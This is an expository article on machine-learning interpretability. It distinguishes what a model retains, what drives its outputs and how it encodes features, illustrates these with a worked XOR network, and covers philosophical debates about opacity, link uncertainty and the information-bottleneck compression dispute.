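# Targets of Understanding in Interpreting Machine-Learning Models: What a Model Retains, What Drives Its Outputs, and How It Encodes Features

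## Three questions about how a model reaches an output

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain, in terms a person can follow, what a trained model computes and why it produces its outputs. Most of the models it studies are neural networks, programs that turn an input (a photograph, a sentence, a row of patient data) into an output (a label, a next word, a risk score) through many multiplications and additions. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), states that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Engineers choose a network's layout and training procedure and can print out every number inside it, but they generally cannot say what it has learned.

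The word "interpretability" has never had a settled meaning. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that many papers called their models interpretable without defining the term, and asked whether understanding should apply to the features, the parameters, the model or the training algorithm. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, sorts the work by what researchers examine. Behavioural interpretability studies inputs and outputs, while mechanistic interpretability studies the internal processes that connect them. In mechanistic work, researchers sometimes look for the algorithm the model runs and sometimes for what its internal states represent.

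Another way to sort it starts from a single *inference*, the computation by which a trained model goes from one input to one output, and asks what a person might want to know about it. There are at least three candidates:

- What does the model keep of its input? A photograph goes in and the word "dog" comes out, so most of the detail disappears somewhere on the way. This is the question of *retention*: how much about the input a reader could still recover at a given stage.
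- What drives the output? Some features of the input, or of the model's internal state, would change the output if they changed, and others would not. The ones that would are the *driving features*.
- How does the model encode a given property? Suppose that a reader can tell from the model's internal numbers whether a sentence is true. The property might sit in one number, or in a weighted sum of thousands, or in some more tangled form. That form is its *encoding*.

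An answer to one of these questions can easily be mistaken for an answer to another. Suppose an auditor finds that a hospital model's internal numbers reveal each patient's sex, and reports that the model bases its risk scores on sex. The report may be true, but the finding establishes only that the model retains this information, not that it drives the scores. All three questions also take the model as the thing to understand, which philosophers of science dispute. Sullivan, in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, treats models as a means to understanding the world, while Shech and Tamir (2023), in *Understanding from Deep Learning Models in Context*, look for some of that understanding in a network's inner layers.

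### From input to output

The smallest working part of a neural network is the unit. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe what it does: it takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through some non-linear function. In their worked example the inputs are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, and the bias 0.5. The sum comes to 0.87, and a function called the sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, turns that into 0.70. A simpler and very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero:

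ReLU(z) = max(z, 0).

A layer is a row of units that all receive the same inputs. For a list of inputs x, a table of weights W and a list of biases b, the layer computes h = g(Wx + b), where g is the non-linear function. The list h is the layer's *activation* for that input. During inference, each later layer takes the previous layer's activation as its input, and the last layer produces the output. Jurafsky and Martin show algebraically that without the non-linear function, any stack of layers is equivalent to a single layer with different weights.

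Large language models follow the same plan with some additions. The model splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer, in which each layer computes an update and adds it to each token's list. Researchers call this list the residual stream. Part of the update comes from attention, which moves information from one token's list to another's, and part comes from a block of ordinary units that processes each token separately. An activation in such a model belongs to a particular layer and a particular token. Information missing from one token's list may still be present in another's.

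A network's weights come from training rather than being written by hand. Training starts with small random weights, runs the network on an example whose correct answer is known, and measures the error with a formula called the loss. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, and the training program adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. This process repeats over a very large number of examples. The loss usually depends only on the network's outputs, so no step in training rewards a unit for representing something a person could name.

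This is one reason why the trained weights alone do not explain how a model reaches an output. Another is that the meaning of a weight depends on what else is in the model. In Lipton's example, a supposedly transparent linear model can show a positive or negative association between vaccination and flu risk, depending on whether it also includes features for old age, infancy or immune deficiency. The problem is worse in a network, because different weights can compute exactly the same function. For example, doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves every output unchanged. Many units in trained networks also respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated things. Researchers call such units polysemantic, and examining them one at a time is of limited use. Finally, Lipton observes that even a linear model or a decision tree stops being transparent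 once it is too big for a person to step through.

A model's weights are the same for every input. Borrowing terms from the philosophy of mind, Chalmers distinguishes what a network has stored, which its weights hold, from what is active at the moment, which its activations hold. An interpreter needs both to explain a particular output.

### What "feature" can mean

All three questions are about features, and the word has at least three uses.

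In statistics and much of applied machine learning, a feature is an input variable, such as a pixel, a word, or a column for blood pressure. This is called an *input feature*.

A *target feature* is a property that a person chooses to look for, such as whether a photograph shows a dog or whether a statement is true. It need not correspond to any one input variable, just as no single pixel is "dog". A target feature is close to what Barez and colleagues call a concept, a distinct and reusable unit of information that can be identified across contexts. However, they also allow concepts that people have no word for, while a target feature always has a name because the interpreter picked it.

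The remaining use of "feature" refers to something inside the model. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) lists four things that researchers have called features: single units, directions, entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, and nodes of a circuit. A direction specifies a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, and reading an activation along a direction means computing that sum. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites activations as sums of a few of them. A circuit is a sub-network that carries out some task.

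Definitions of internal features also differ in how much they require. Barez and colleagues require that a feature both predict the presence of its concept and have a causal role in how the concept shows up in behaviour. Joshi and colleagues call any subspace of the model's internal representation a feature and leave further evidence to establish whether it means anything. This looser definition is more useful for keeping the three questions separate, because the stricter one already includes claims about encoding and about what drives outputs. Under the stricter definition, someone who says "the model has an honesty feature" is already claiming that the feature predicts the presence of honesty and affects how honesty shows up in behaviour.

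Practical evidence also supports treating a label on an internal direction as a hypothesis about that direction. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), an analysis of features from sparse autoencoders, reports many cases in which a feature's automatic label did not fit the text that activated it or the effect of artificially turning it up. Some features followed familiar concepts, but many others did not map cleanly onto any human category.

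### A network small enough to check by hand

Nobody knows the right answers to the three questions in advance for a large model, but they are easy to see in a very small one. A classic example, slightly extended, shows the differences.

The example concerns XOR, or "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1 and otherwise 0. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit of the kind then in use cannot compute XOR. If the four possible inputs are plotted as the corners of a square, no straight line separates the two corners where XOR is 1 from the two where it is 0. Adding a layer of hidden units, which lie between input and output, solves the problem, and Jurafsky and Martin reproduce a standard solution with two hidden units. The version below adds a third input and a third hidden unit, which contribute nothing to the answer.

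The inputs a, b and c are independent fair bits: each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the others are. The hidden layer computes

h1 = ReLU(a + b), h2 = ReLU(a + b − 1), h3 = c,

and the output is

h1 − 2·h2 + 0·h3.

| a | b | c | h1 | h2 | h3 | Output (a XOR b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
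| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first question is what the model retains. A reader who sees only the three hidden numbers can always tell what c was, because h3 is a copy of it. The reader can also tell how many of a and b were 1, but not which one it was when only one was. For a given c, the inputs a = 0, b = 1 and a = 1, b = 0 produce identical activations, so the eight inputs yield only six distinct activations. This loss is useful because, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, merging the two positive cases of XOR into one point allows a straight line to separate them from the rest.

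Flipping a or b in any row, with the other two inputs held fixed, flips the output. Flipping c never changes the output, because the weight on h3 is zero. So a and b drive the output and c does not, even though c is the only input that the layer preserves perfectly. Conversely, a drives the output in every row, but in half of the rows it cannot be recovered from the hidden layer.

For the question of encoding, let the target feature be a XOR b. No single hidden unit tracks it. The unit h3 is unrelated to it. When h2 is 1, XOR must be 0, but when h2 is 0, XOR can be 0 or 1. As h1 rises from 0 to 1 to 2, XOR goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0, so no cut-off on h1 gives the right answer. The weighted sum h1 − 2·h2 equals XOR in every row, so the feature lies along the direction with weights (1, −2, 0).

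The statement that no single unit encodes XOR holds for readers who can only compare a unit with a cut-off. It fails for a reader who can test whether h1 is exactly 1, because that test determines XOR from h1 alone. Claims about encoding nearly always depend on an assumption about who is reading and what that reader may compute, and papers do not always state it.

The example is also simpler than most because the direction that carries XOR is the set of weights that the output uses, since the network computes XOR. In a large model, the direction is usually unknown, and the output may never use the target feature. The bit c is such an unused feature in this network. The direction (0, 0, 1) reads it without error, but it has no effect on anything downstream.

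### Mutual information, probes and interventions

Three tools do much of the work in research on these questions, and each is at its best on a different one.

*Mutual information* is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Barez and colleagues give the usual formula,

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H(X) is the entropy of X, a measure of how uncertain one is about it, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. A fair bit has an entropy of exactly one bit. In the XOR network, h3 and c share one bit of mutual information, while h3 and a share none. Mutual information suits the question of retention because it ignores form altogether: scramble an activation in any way that someone could in principle undo, and the figure stays the same. For that very reason it is no help with encoding. It does not establish what causes what either,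 as Barez and colleagues note of information measures in general.

A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a target feature from activations. Probes are very often linear, meaning they can only compare a weighted sum with a cut-off. A linear probe that reads h1, h2 and h3 can get a XOR b right in all eight rows of the table, while a linear classifier that reads a, b and c directly can get at most six right. The input already determined XOR completely, so the hidden layer added no information about it. The layer changed the form of that information, and a probe can detect this change, but it does not necessarily recover the form the network uses. Given a suitable cut-off, any direction with weights (1, −k, 0) separates the cases if k is greater than 1. Training might produce a probe with any such k, whereas the network uses k = 2.

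An *intervention* is a deliberate change to an input or an activation to see how the output responds. For example, a researcher can change h3 from 0 to 1 in one row while keeping h1 and h2 fixed, and the output stays the same. Joshi and colleagues also count changes to a model's weights as interventions, and they stress that interventions and probes support different claims. Their example is refusal, when a chatbot declines a harmful request. If the activations at some layer predict whether the chatbot will refuse, a researcher may say that refusal is decodable there. To say that the layer influences refusal, the researcher has to replace the activation and measure whether the refusal rate changes. The activation could predict refusal without influencing it if something computed earlier affects both.

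The same problem can arise in the XOR network. Suppose the bits were not independent, and c always equaled a XOR b in the data. A probe that read only h3 would then predict the output perfectly, even though changing h3 would still not affect the output.

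## Is the model or the world the thing to be understood?

A researcher who trains a network on pneumonia records may want to understand pneumonia, the *phenomenon* that the data are about, and have little interest in the network itself. What the network retains, what drives its outputs and how it encodes features are all facts about the network, so they help this researcher only if something connects the network to the disease. Philosophers of science disagree about how much of a network someone has to understand before using it to understand a phenomenon.

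The disagreement affects where research effort should go. If understanding pneumonia requires understanding the network, then scientists in every field that relies on deep learning have to wait for interpretability research. If it does not, more effort should go to clinical trials and other outside evidence, and much of the network can stay unexplained.

### Opacity and link uncertainty

Sullivan (2022) makes the case for outside evidence in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, starting with a model that is not a neural network. In 1971 Thomas Schelling simulated a neighbourhood as a grid with two types of resident. If more than 70 per cent of a resident's neighbours are of the other type, the resident moves to the closest empty square, and this repeats until nobody moves. The grid ends up segregated, even though every resident would tolerate being in a local minority.

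The rules of Schelling's simulation explain how the simulation works. The simulation also shows how segregation could arise from individual preferences alone, without institutional racism. Philosophers call this a how-possibly explanation because it exhibits a possible mechanism. Explaining why actual cities are segregated is harder. Such a how-actually explanation needs evidence that real people move for the same reasons as the simulated ones, and researchers found some limited evidence of this only in the early 1990s. Sullivan uses the term *link uncertainty* for a lack of scientific and empirical support for the link between a model and its phenomenon.

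Opacity is a separate problem on this account. Schelling first ran the model with coins on a checkerboard, and later researchers programmed it in many ways, but none of these choices affects what we can learn from the model about segregation. A climate model may need to compute factorials, such as 4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. One program might use a procedure that calls itself on smaller and smaller numbers, and another might keep a running product, but a climatologist doesn't need to know which. Sullivan calls this kind of opacity an implementation black box. It hinders understanding if the question is about the implementation, or if the box hides everything except inputs and outputs. A person who knew only that scattered dots go into Schelling's program and clustered dots come out would learn nothing about why neighbourhoods segregate.

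Sullivan thinks deep networks are not that opaque, because engineers know how they trained and tested the networks and can check them with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected its classification. Such a map can show that a network tells wolves from dogs by the snow in the background.

Sullivan then compares three networks that are about equally opaque. Researchers at Mount Sinai built one, Deep Patient, from the medical records of over 700,000 people. In a test on 76,214 patients and 78 medical problems, it improved predictive accuracy by 15 per cent. It did well on schizophrenia, which doctors find hard to predict, but had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes. The researchers suspected this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so how often patients are tested does little to predict who will fall ill. Sullivan infers that the network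 partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests. Deep Patient therefore provides how-possibly explanations and hypotheses for further study, but doesn't enable us to understand why people develop these diseases.

Another network classifies photographs of moles, and its makers report that it outperforms dermatologists at spotting melanoma. Medicine already has extensive evidence connecting a mole's appearance with cancer, so the link is strong, but only for skin like that in the training photographs, which was mostly white. The third network predicts people's sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Given five photographs per person, it could tell a gay man from a straight man with 91 per cent accuracy, and a lesbian from a straight woman with 83 per cent. Its makers took this as support for a theory that traces sexual orientation to hormone exposure before birth, but they also noted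 that the network relied on grooming and on conventions for dating photographs, which have nothing to do with prenatal hormones. The three networks are equally opaque but provide different amounts of understanding, so Sullivan concludes that link uncertainty explains the difference.

### Whether the network can stay a black box

The philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart agree with Sullivan that a model needs a suitable link to the phenomenon it models, but they reject the further claim that scientists need no better understanding of deep networks than they already have. They object that a comparison that holds opacity fixed can show that the link matters but not that opacity is irrelevant, just as a trial in which every patient takes the same dose cannot show that the dose is irrelevant.

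They first criticise the comparison with factorials. A climatologist can know what a factorial is without attending to how a program computes it, but nobody knows in the same way which function a network computes. Their example is a network that recognises handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels. If each pixel is either black or white, there are 2^784 possible images, or about 10^236. The standard dataset has correct labels for 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. For all other images, the engineers know only that the network probably approximates human judgement, which they cannot state as a short rule. Schelling's model also differs from a network, because Schelling chose its rules and could state them in a sentence, whereas a network's rules come out of training.

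Räz and Beisbart also doubt that saliency maps can fill the gap. A saliency map describes how the output responds to small changes around a single input. A slightly different input may produce a quite different map, so a reassuring map doesn't guarantee that the model is sound.

The answer depends largely on what "understanding" means. Räz and Beisbart distinguish explanatory understanding, which requires something close to a correct explanation of why something happens, from objectual understanding, which requires only some grasp of how the items in a domain are related. Correlations found by a network can contribute to objectual understanding even if nobody can explain the network. Accurate predictions, how-possibly explanations and fruitful hypotheses all help towards explanatory understanding, but a researcher could have all of them and still not know why a disease develops.

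Räz and Beisbart's main argument is that if nobody knows why a network predicts well, it may be doing so for reasons unconnected with the causes of the phenomenon. Researchers have struggled to explain this success. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained networks on standard image datasets whose labels they had shuffled at random. The networks still fitted the training images, which they could do only by memorising them, and they failed on new images. Networks trained with the true labels do well on new images, so they must have done more than memorise. The usual statistical measures of a model's tendency to memorise did not account for the difference, and in a 2021 update the researchers still described a full mathematical account as challenging.

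Sullivan could answer that reliance on an accidental pattern is just what link uncertainty means. Räz and Beisbart reply that which features a network uses, and how it combines them, are facts about the network. They conclude that the two kinds of ignorance are not independent, because reducing one usually reduces the other. This seems right for the features that drive a network's outputs, since these are properties of the network and identifying them often reveals a bad link, but it is less clearly right for the finer details of implementation. Räz and Beisbart do not show that a doctor who knows which features drive a risk score would understand the disease better by also knowing how the fourth layer encodes them.

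### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

A well-known medical case tests both positions. Researchers trained a highly accurate neural network to predict which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as low risk, although asthma does not protect against pneumonia. Hospitals knew these patients were in danger and treated them accordingly, which lowered their death rate.

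Some invented numbers make the structure clear. Suppose that 10 per cent of pneumonia patients without asthma die under ordinary care. Among patients with asthma, 20 per cent would die under ordinary care, but the hospital sends them all to intensive care, where 5 per cent die. A network that learns the hospital's records perfectly will estimate

P(death | asthma) = 0.05 and P(death | no asthma) = 0.10.

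Both figures are correct, but a doctor deciding whom to send home needs to know what fraction of asthma patients would die under ordinary care. That fraction is 0.20, and the records contain no patients from whom anyone could estimate it. Knowing all the network's weights would not help, because its training data lacked that information too.

Shech and Tamir distinguish two ways in which the link between model and phenomenon can fail. An empirical failure occurs when the model has no well-supported connection to its target. A representational failure occurs when the data and the model do not adequately represent the target, even if they are empirically connected to it. Sullivan accepts the distinction and applies it to the pneumonia case. The network found a real empirical link between asthma and survival, but it did not represent what doctors needed to plan treatment. More data from the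 same hospital would only have confirmed the link.

Looking at what drives the network's output would still have been useful, because it would have revealed that a record of asthma lowers the risk score, which any doctor would have found suspicious. According to Rich Caruana and colleagues, who retold the story in 2015, researchers noticed the problem in a simpler model with readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers risk. This fits Sullivan's view well, since Sullivan lists comparing an opaque model with a transparent one as a way to reduce link uncertainty. It also partly supports Räz and Beisbart, because someone had to learn what a model was doing with asthma. But nobody had to look inside the neural network, and the explanation came from knowledge of how hospitals treat asthma.

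### Map ink, subway stations and relationships in the data

Shech and Tamir agree with Sullivan that some details of implementation are irrelevant, just as a map works equally well in red or blue ink. But they deny that all of a model's details are irrelevant in this way. Getting the connections between stations wrong, for example, ruins a subway map. They therefore distinguish implementation irrelevance, which covers choices like ink color, from functionally approximate irrelevance. The latter covers features that matter to the thing under study, like the map's connections, but whose exact form a person may be able to ignore in a given context.

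The same distinction applies to networks. Rescaling a ReLU unit's weights without changing any output is like changing the ink on a map. How strongly the network's output depends on asthma is more like the layout of the stations. A researcher may be able to work with an approximate account of that dependence, but needs some account of it.

Sullivan doubts that there is a difference in kind. A program that draws a map of the New York subway must get the connections right, but it can store and compute them in many ways, which count as implementation. Each step also has sub-steps, so what counts as the goal at one level counts as implementation at the level above. What is relevant depends on what someone wants to understand. Even the choice of programming language, which seems trivial, is relevant to someone who wants to know why a deployed system crashes, because some languages rule out errors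 that others allow.

This reply is persuasive up to a point, but the distinction is still useful. Once the researcher has fixed a question, some details could never affect the answer, while others do affect it but only need to be roughly right. Shech and Tamir also propose a practical check, which Sullivan accepts. If several interpretability methods pick out the same features of a model as most important, a researcher needs to know less about how the model makes its estimates. This check assumes that the methods do not share a flaw.

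The larger dispute is about what users of such a model come to understand. Shech and Tamir hypothesise that users come to understand "the relationship(s) of features represented by the data". On this view, a pneumonia network can help people understand how asthma, age and survival vary together in the records, but it would be inappropriate to expect it to explain causally why asthma predicts survival. Shech and Tamir think the hidden layers can help by revealing how the network organises the relevant information.

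Sullivan calls the hypothesis model-centric. Scientists usually treat relationships in data as a means to some further end, in this case understanding the disease. A model can *induce* an explanation without being one. It suggests a possible cause, further research tests the suggestion, and the explanation consists of the suggestion together with the evidence. Models routinely play this role in the rest of science, so restricting machine-learning models to relationships in data would separate them from other scientific models.

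A person could be trying to understand three things here: the network, the statistical pattern in the hospital's records, and the disease. The pattern, a relationship between asthma and survival, was in the records before anyone trained a network on them, and a different network could learn it too. "Model-centric" is not quite the right word for Shech and Tamir's hypothesis, because the hypothesis is about the pattern. Sullivan's complaint that the pattern is not the disease still stands, as does Shech and Tamir's warning that the network alone cannot take anyone from the pattern to the disease.

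Shech and Tamir keep to this modest view in their rejoinder. Khalifa, Lawler and Shech, in their introduction to the edited volume *Scientific Understanding and Representation*, summarise it as advice to moderate expectations of machine-learning models. In the rejoinder, Shech and Tamir distinguish epistemic risk, the risk that an inference from a model is false, from practical risk, the risk of acting or not acting on that inference. Concluding from the records that asthma patients rarely die of pneumonia carries a small epistemic risk, but sending them home on that basis carries a large practical risk. Shech and Tamir argue that epistemic risk is not especially a problem of machine learning, since inferences from any scientific model may be false.

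By this stage, the two sides disagree less than their labels suggest. Sullivan has long held that most machine-learning models provide only how-possibly explanations, which other research must confirm. The two sides still disagree about whether the model deserves part of the credit for the understanding that this research produces.

### Auditing a model and learning from it

The difference between a network and the pattern it has learned also affects which interpretability method a scientist should use. Timo Freiesleben and colleagues argue that many methods conflate auditing a model, to learn how that particular model behaves, with using it to draw scientific inferences about the phenomenon it models.

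In older kinds of statistics, understanding the model often means understanding the world too. If the assumptions of a simple linear model of blood pressure hold, a scientist can read its age coefficient as the average difference in blood pressure associated with each additional year of age. A neural network's parameters have no such meaning. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore advise scientists to stop reading individual parameters and treat the whole model as an estimate of a conditional probability distribution, P(Y | X), which gives the probability of each value of the outcome Y given the predictors X. The scientist starts with a question about X and Y and works out whether this distribution could answer it. If so, the scientist estimates the answer using the trained model and the available data, then calculates how uncertain the estimate is.

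The XOR network illustrates how far apart the two goals can be. Suppose again that the third bit, c, always equals a XOR b in the data, and imagine another network that simply copies c to its output. Both are always right on these data. An audit finds that the first network depends on a and b and not at all on c, while the second depends only on c. An inference about the data should come out the same whichever network the scientist uses. If Y is the correct answer, then

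P(Y = 1 | c = 1) = 1, P(Y = 1 | c = 0) = 0 and P(Y = 1 | a = 1) = 1/2.

c predicts the answer perfectly and a alone does not predict it at all, even though the first network's output depends on a and not on c. An auditor who reported that c is unimportant would be describing the network correctly, but would be wrong if the claim were about the data.

This approach has the same limit as in the pneumonia example. P(Y | X) describes outcomes under the conditions in which the data were collected, so using it to predict what would happen if hospitals changed their treatment requires further causal assumptions.

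Researchers also dispute whether a network represents its target phenomenon at all. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) argues that it does, but as a highly idealised model. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) is more sceptical. Demanding accounts of representation require scientists to interpret a model as standing for its target, which nobody does for an ordinary network. Less demanding accounts require only that people can draw conclusions about the target by reasoning about the model, but an ordinary network may meet this requirement only trivially. The paper proposes that a network does represent its target, in the less demanding sense, if its designers built theoretical knowledge of the target into its architecture. Representation would then depend partly on what the designers knew, which studying the trained weights alone could not establish.

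### When the model itself is the target

For some purposes, the network is the thing to be understood. For example, a company that deploys a chatbot needs to understand that chatbot, regardless of what is true of the world it talks about.

Chalmers proposes propositional interpretability, which aims to explain an AI system in terms of its propositional attitudes. These are states such as believing a proposition, wanting it to be true or giving it some probability, where the proposition might be that it is hot outside. People explain one another in these terms, and Chalmers expects them to be central to explaining AI systems too. The ideal would be a "thought log", a running record of a system's relevant attitudes. Finding a direction for "asthma" in a network's activations would not be enough, because it would not show whether the network represents the proposition that asthma patients are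 low risk, or whether it treats that proposition as true, as probable or as something to bring about. An interpreter who established that the network believes this proposition would learn something about the network but nothing new about asthma.

In a separate paper in *Synthese*, Shech and Tamir also ask whether a network could show signs of understanding something. They collect factors that philosophers associate with understanding, treat them as evidence of understanding rather than as its definition, and look for counterparts that researchers can measure in a network. They do not attribute the mental activity of persons to current networks.

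| Factor | Example from human understanding | Measurable counterpart in a network |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable and robust performance | A child recognises cats it has never seen, and also cartoon cats | Accuracy on new examples and on related tasks |
| Information relevance | A new collar does not confuse the child | How much a layer keeps of what the task needs, and how little of anything else |
| Well-structured representation | A driver learns a map instead of a list of routes | How far a layer keeps separate factors of the input apart (disentanglement) |

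The driver example shows why structure should count as well as performance. Someone who has memorised directions between every pair of places in a city may drive as well as someone who knows the map. But when a road closes, only the second driver can find a new route for the trips that used it. Their performance on ordinary days therefore doesn't reveal which of them knows the map.

### A network that predicts orbits without learning gravity

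In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues tried a test of this kind on planetary motion. Physics supplies an unusually clear standard here. Kepler's laws describe how planets move, and Newton later explained these motions with a single law, according to which the gravitational force between two bodies is

F = G·m₁·m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A system could in principle predict orbits very well without anything that corresponds to this equation.

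Vafa and colleagues simulated about ten million sequences of planetary positions in made-up solar systems that obeyed Newton's law. They trained a transformer with roughly a hundred million parameters to predict the planets' next positions, and its predictions on new systems were almost perfect. They then gave it a small amount of further training to predict the force acting on a planet. Many rules can fit a small dataset, so the way a network generalises from one should reveal its existing inductive biases. A network that had organised its predictions around Newton's law should learn to predict forces easily.

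The transformer's force predictions were poor. The researchers also used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law that best described these predictions. The resulting formulas were not Newton's, and they changed from one sample of solar systems to another. A comparison method with direct access to the true masses and positions did recover the correct law. The researchers concluded that the transformer behaved as if it relied on rules of thumb specific to its original task.

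The result fits a more general hypothesis in *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning* (Freeborn, 2026). Deep networks can fit the same data in many ways, and the hypothesis is that training usually finds a patchwork of local solutions first and, once the predictions are good enough, there is little pressure to replace it with a single structure. Freeborn allows that unification can happen, typically when training strongly favours simpler solutions. The orbit experiment is therefore evidence about one network and one training procedure, and a different procedure might well do better.

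The same question arises in weather forecasting, where there is no known answer to check against. *Digging deeper with deep learning?* describes an ensemble of 32 networks that predict four weather variables across the globe from their values at two earlier times, plus data on topography and sunlight. Their forecasts were only slightly worse than those of the established method, but that accuracy alone does not show whether the networks have learned anything like atmospheric physics.

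The orbit experiment also bears on Sullivan's dispute with Räz and Beisbart, because it removes most of the link uncertainty. Vafa and colleagues generated the data themselves, so they knew which law had produced the orbits. The network still gave no how-actually explanation of the orbits, so a strong link between data and phenomenon is not enough for explanatory understanding. Räz and Beisbart can cite this as a case where the predictions were accurate and only a closer study of the network revealed the failure. But Vafa and colleagues conducted that study by retraining the network on a new task and examining its outputs, without reading its weights or activations. Their method is much closer to the external testing that Sullivan recommends.

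## What a layer retains from its input

The standard measure of retention is I(X; T), the mutual information between the input X and a layer's activation T. An ordinary network always turns the same input into the same activation, so knowing X removes all uncertainty about T, and the formula simplifies to

I(X; T) = H(T) − H(T | X) = H(T).

Retention then depends only on how many different activations the layer produces and how often it produces each of them.

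In the XOR network, the three input bits have an entropy of 3 bits, and the eight equally likely inputs produce six different hidden activations. Four of these activations have probability 1/8. The other two each come from a pair of inputs and have probability 1/4. An activation with probability p adds p × log₂(1/p) to the entropy, so

H(T) = 4 × (1/8 × 3) + 2 × (1/4 × 2) = 2.5 bits.

The missing half bit would identify which input, a or b, was 1 when only one was. This uncertainty is one bit in half of the rows, so it averages half a bit. The output is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so it retains 1 bit.

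The figures from input to output are 3, 2.5 and 1. Such a sequence can never rise, because each layer computes its activation from the previous layer's and so cannot contain information about the input that the previous layer lacked. This rule is called the data processing inequality.

### Sufficiency, minimality and the information bottleneck

The XOR task needs only one of the 2.5 bits in the hidden layer. Statisticians have two terms for this situation. A representation T is *sufficient* for a property Y if it contains everything that the input contains about Y:

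I(T; Y) = I(X; Y).

A sufficient representation is also *minimal* if no other sufficient representation retains less of the input. When Y is a XOR b, the hidden layer and the output are both sufficient, but only the output is minimal. The hidden layer retains 1.5 surplus bits: one bit is c, and the remaining half bit distinguishes a = b = 0 from a = b = 1, both of which give Y = 0.

Exact minimal sufficient representations exist only for special kinds of data. In 1999 Naftali Tishby and colleagues therefore proposed a trade-off called the *information bottleneck*. It looks for the representation T that minimises

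I(X; T) − β·I(T; Y).

The first term adds a penalty of 1 for each bit that T retains about the input, and the second subtracts a reward of β for each bit that T contains about Y, so lower scores are better. In the XOR network, the hidden layer scores 2.5 − β, the output scores 1 − β, and a representation that ignores the input scores 0. The output is the best of the three if β is greater than 1, but ignoring the input is best if β is less than 1, because the reward for one bit about the answer is then smaller than the penalty for retaining one bit about the input.

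### The dispute over compression

In 2015 Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky suggested that the layers of a well-trained network approach this optimum. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tested this on small networks that sorted the 4,096 possible 12-bit inputs into two classes. Most of the units used tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. To measure information, the researchers divided that range into 30 equal bins and treated two of a layer's activations as identical if every unit fell into the same bin for both. They repeated the training 50 times, starting from different random weights each time.

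Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby saw two phases in training. During the first few hundred passes through the data, the layers gained information about the correct label. For thousands of passes after that, the layers slowly lost information about the input, which the two researchers called compression. They attributed it to the noise in stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which uses a small random batch of examples at each step. They believed that compression was largely responsible for deep networks' ability to avoid overfitting, but they wrote that the pattern needed checking on larger problems.

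Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the result with the original code and then replaced tanh with ReLU. The ReLU layers' information about the input rose throughout training, with no compression phase. The same contrast appeared in larger networks trained on handwritten digits and with two other ways of estimating mutual information.

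In a network with a single hidden unit, that unit multiplies its input by a weight w and applies tanh. When w is small, the activations sit in the middle of tanh's range, and they spread over more bins as w grows. Once w is large, almost every activation is close to −1 or 1, so almost all of them fall in the two outermost bins and the measured information drops to about one bit. ReLU has no upper limit, so its positive activations keep spreading over more bins as w grows.

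Saxe and colleagues also tested whether batch noise causes compression and whether compression helps networks generalise. Networks that used the whole training set at every step, and so had no batch noise, compressed about as much as those that had it. Some networks generalised well without compressing, and some compressed without generalising well. Consistent with part of the original intuition, when only some of the inputs mattered to the task, hidden layers lost information about the irrelevant ones, but they did so while fitting the relevant ones and not in a separate later phase.

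According to Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2022), in *Information Bottleneck*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby responded to an early version of the critique with a post that accused the critics of not knowing how to estimate mutual information, and offered a ReLU network that did show both phases.

In these networks the true mutual information does not change during training, so better estimators could not have settled the matter. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues explain in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that with activation functions such as tanh, I(X; T) is infinite if the inputs vary continuously. If the inputs come from a finite set, it equals H(X) for almost any choice of weights. In the 2017 experiment it was therefore 12 bits throughout training, and every rise or fall in the published curves came from the binning.

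The XOR network shows that a tiny change in weights can undo an exact loss of information. Its hidden layer merges a = 1, b = 0 with a = 0, b = 1 only because a and b have exactly equal weights. If the weight on b changes from 1 to 1.001 in both units, h1 becomes 1 for the first input and 1.001 for the second, and the hidden layer retains all 3 bits. Even the output then retains 2 bits instead of 1, because its four possible values are 0, 0.999, 1 and −0.001. Rounding the output still gives XOR, so for practical purposes the network has not changed.

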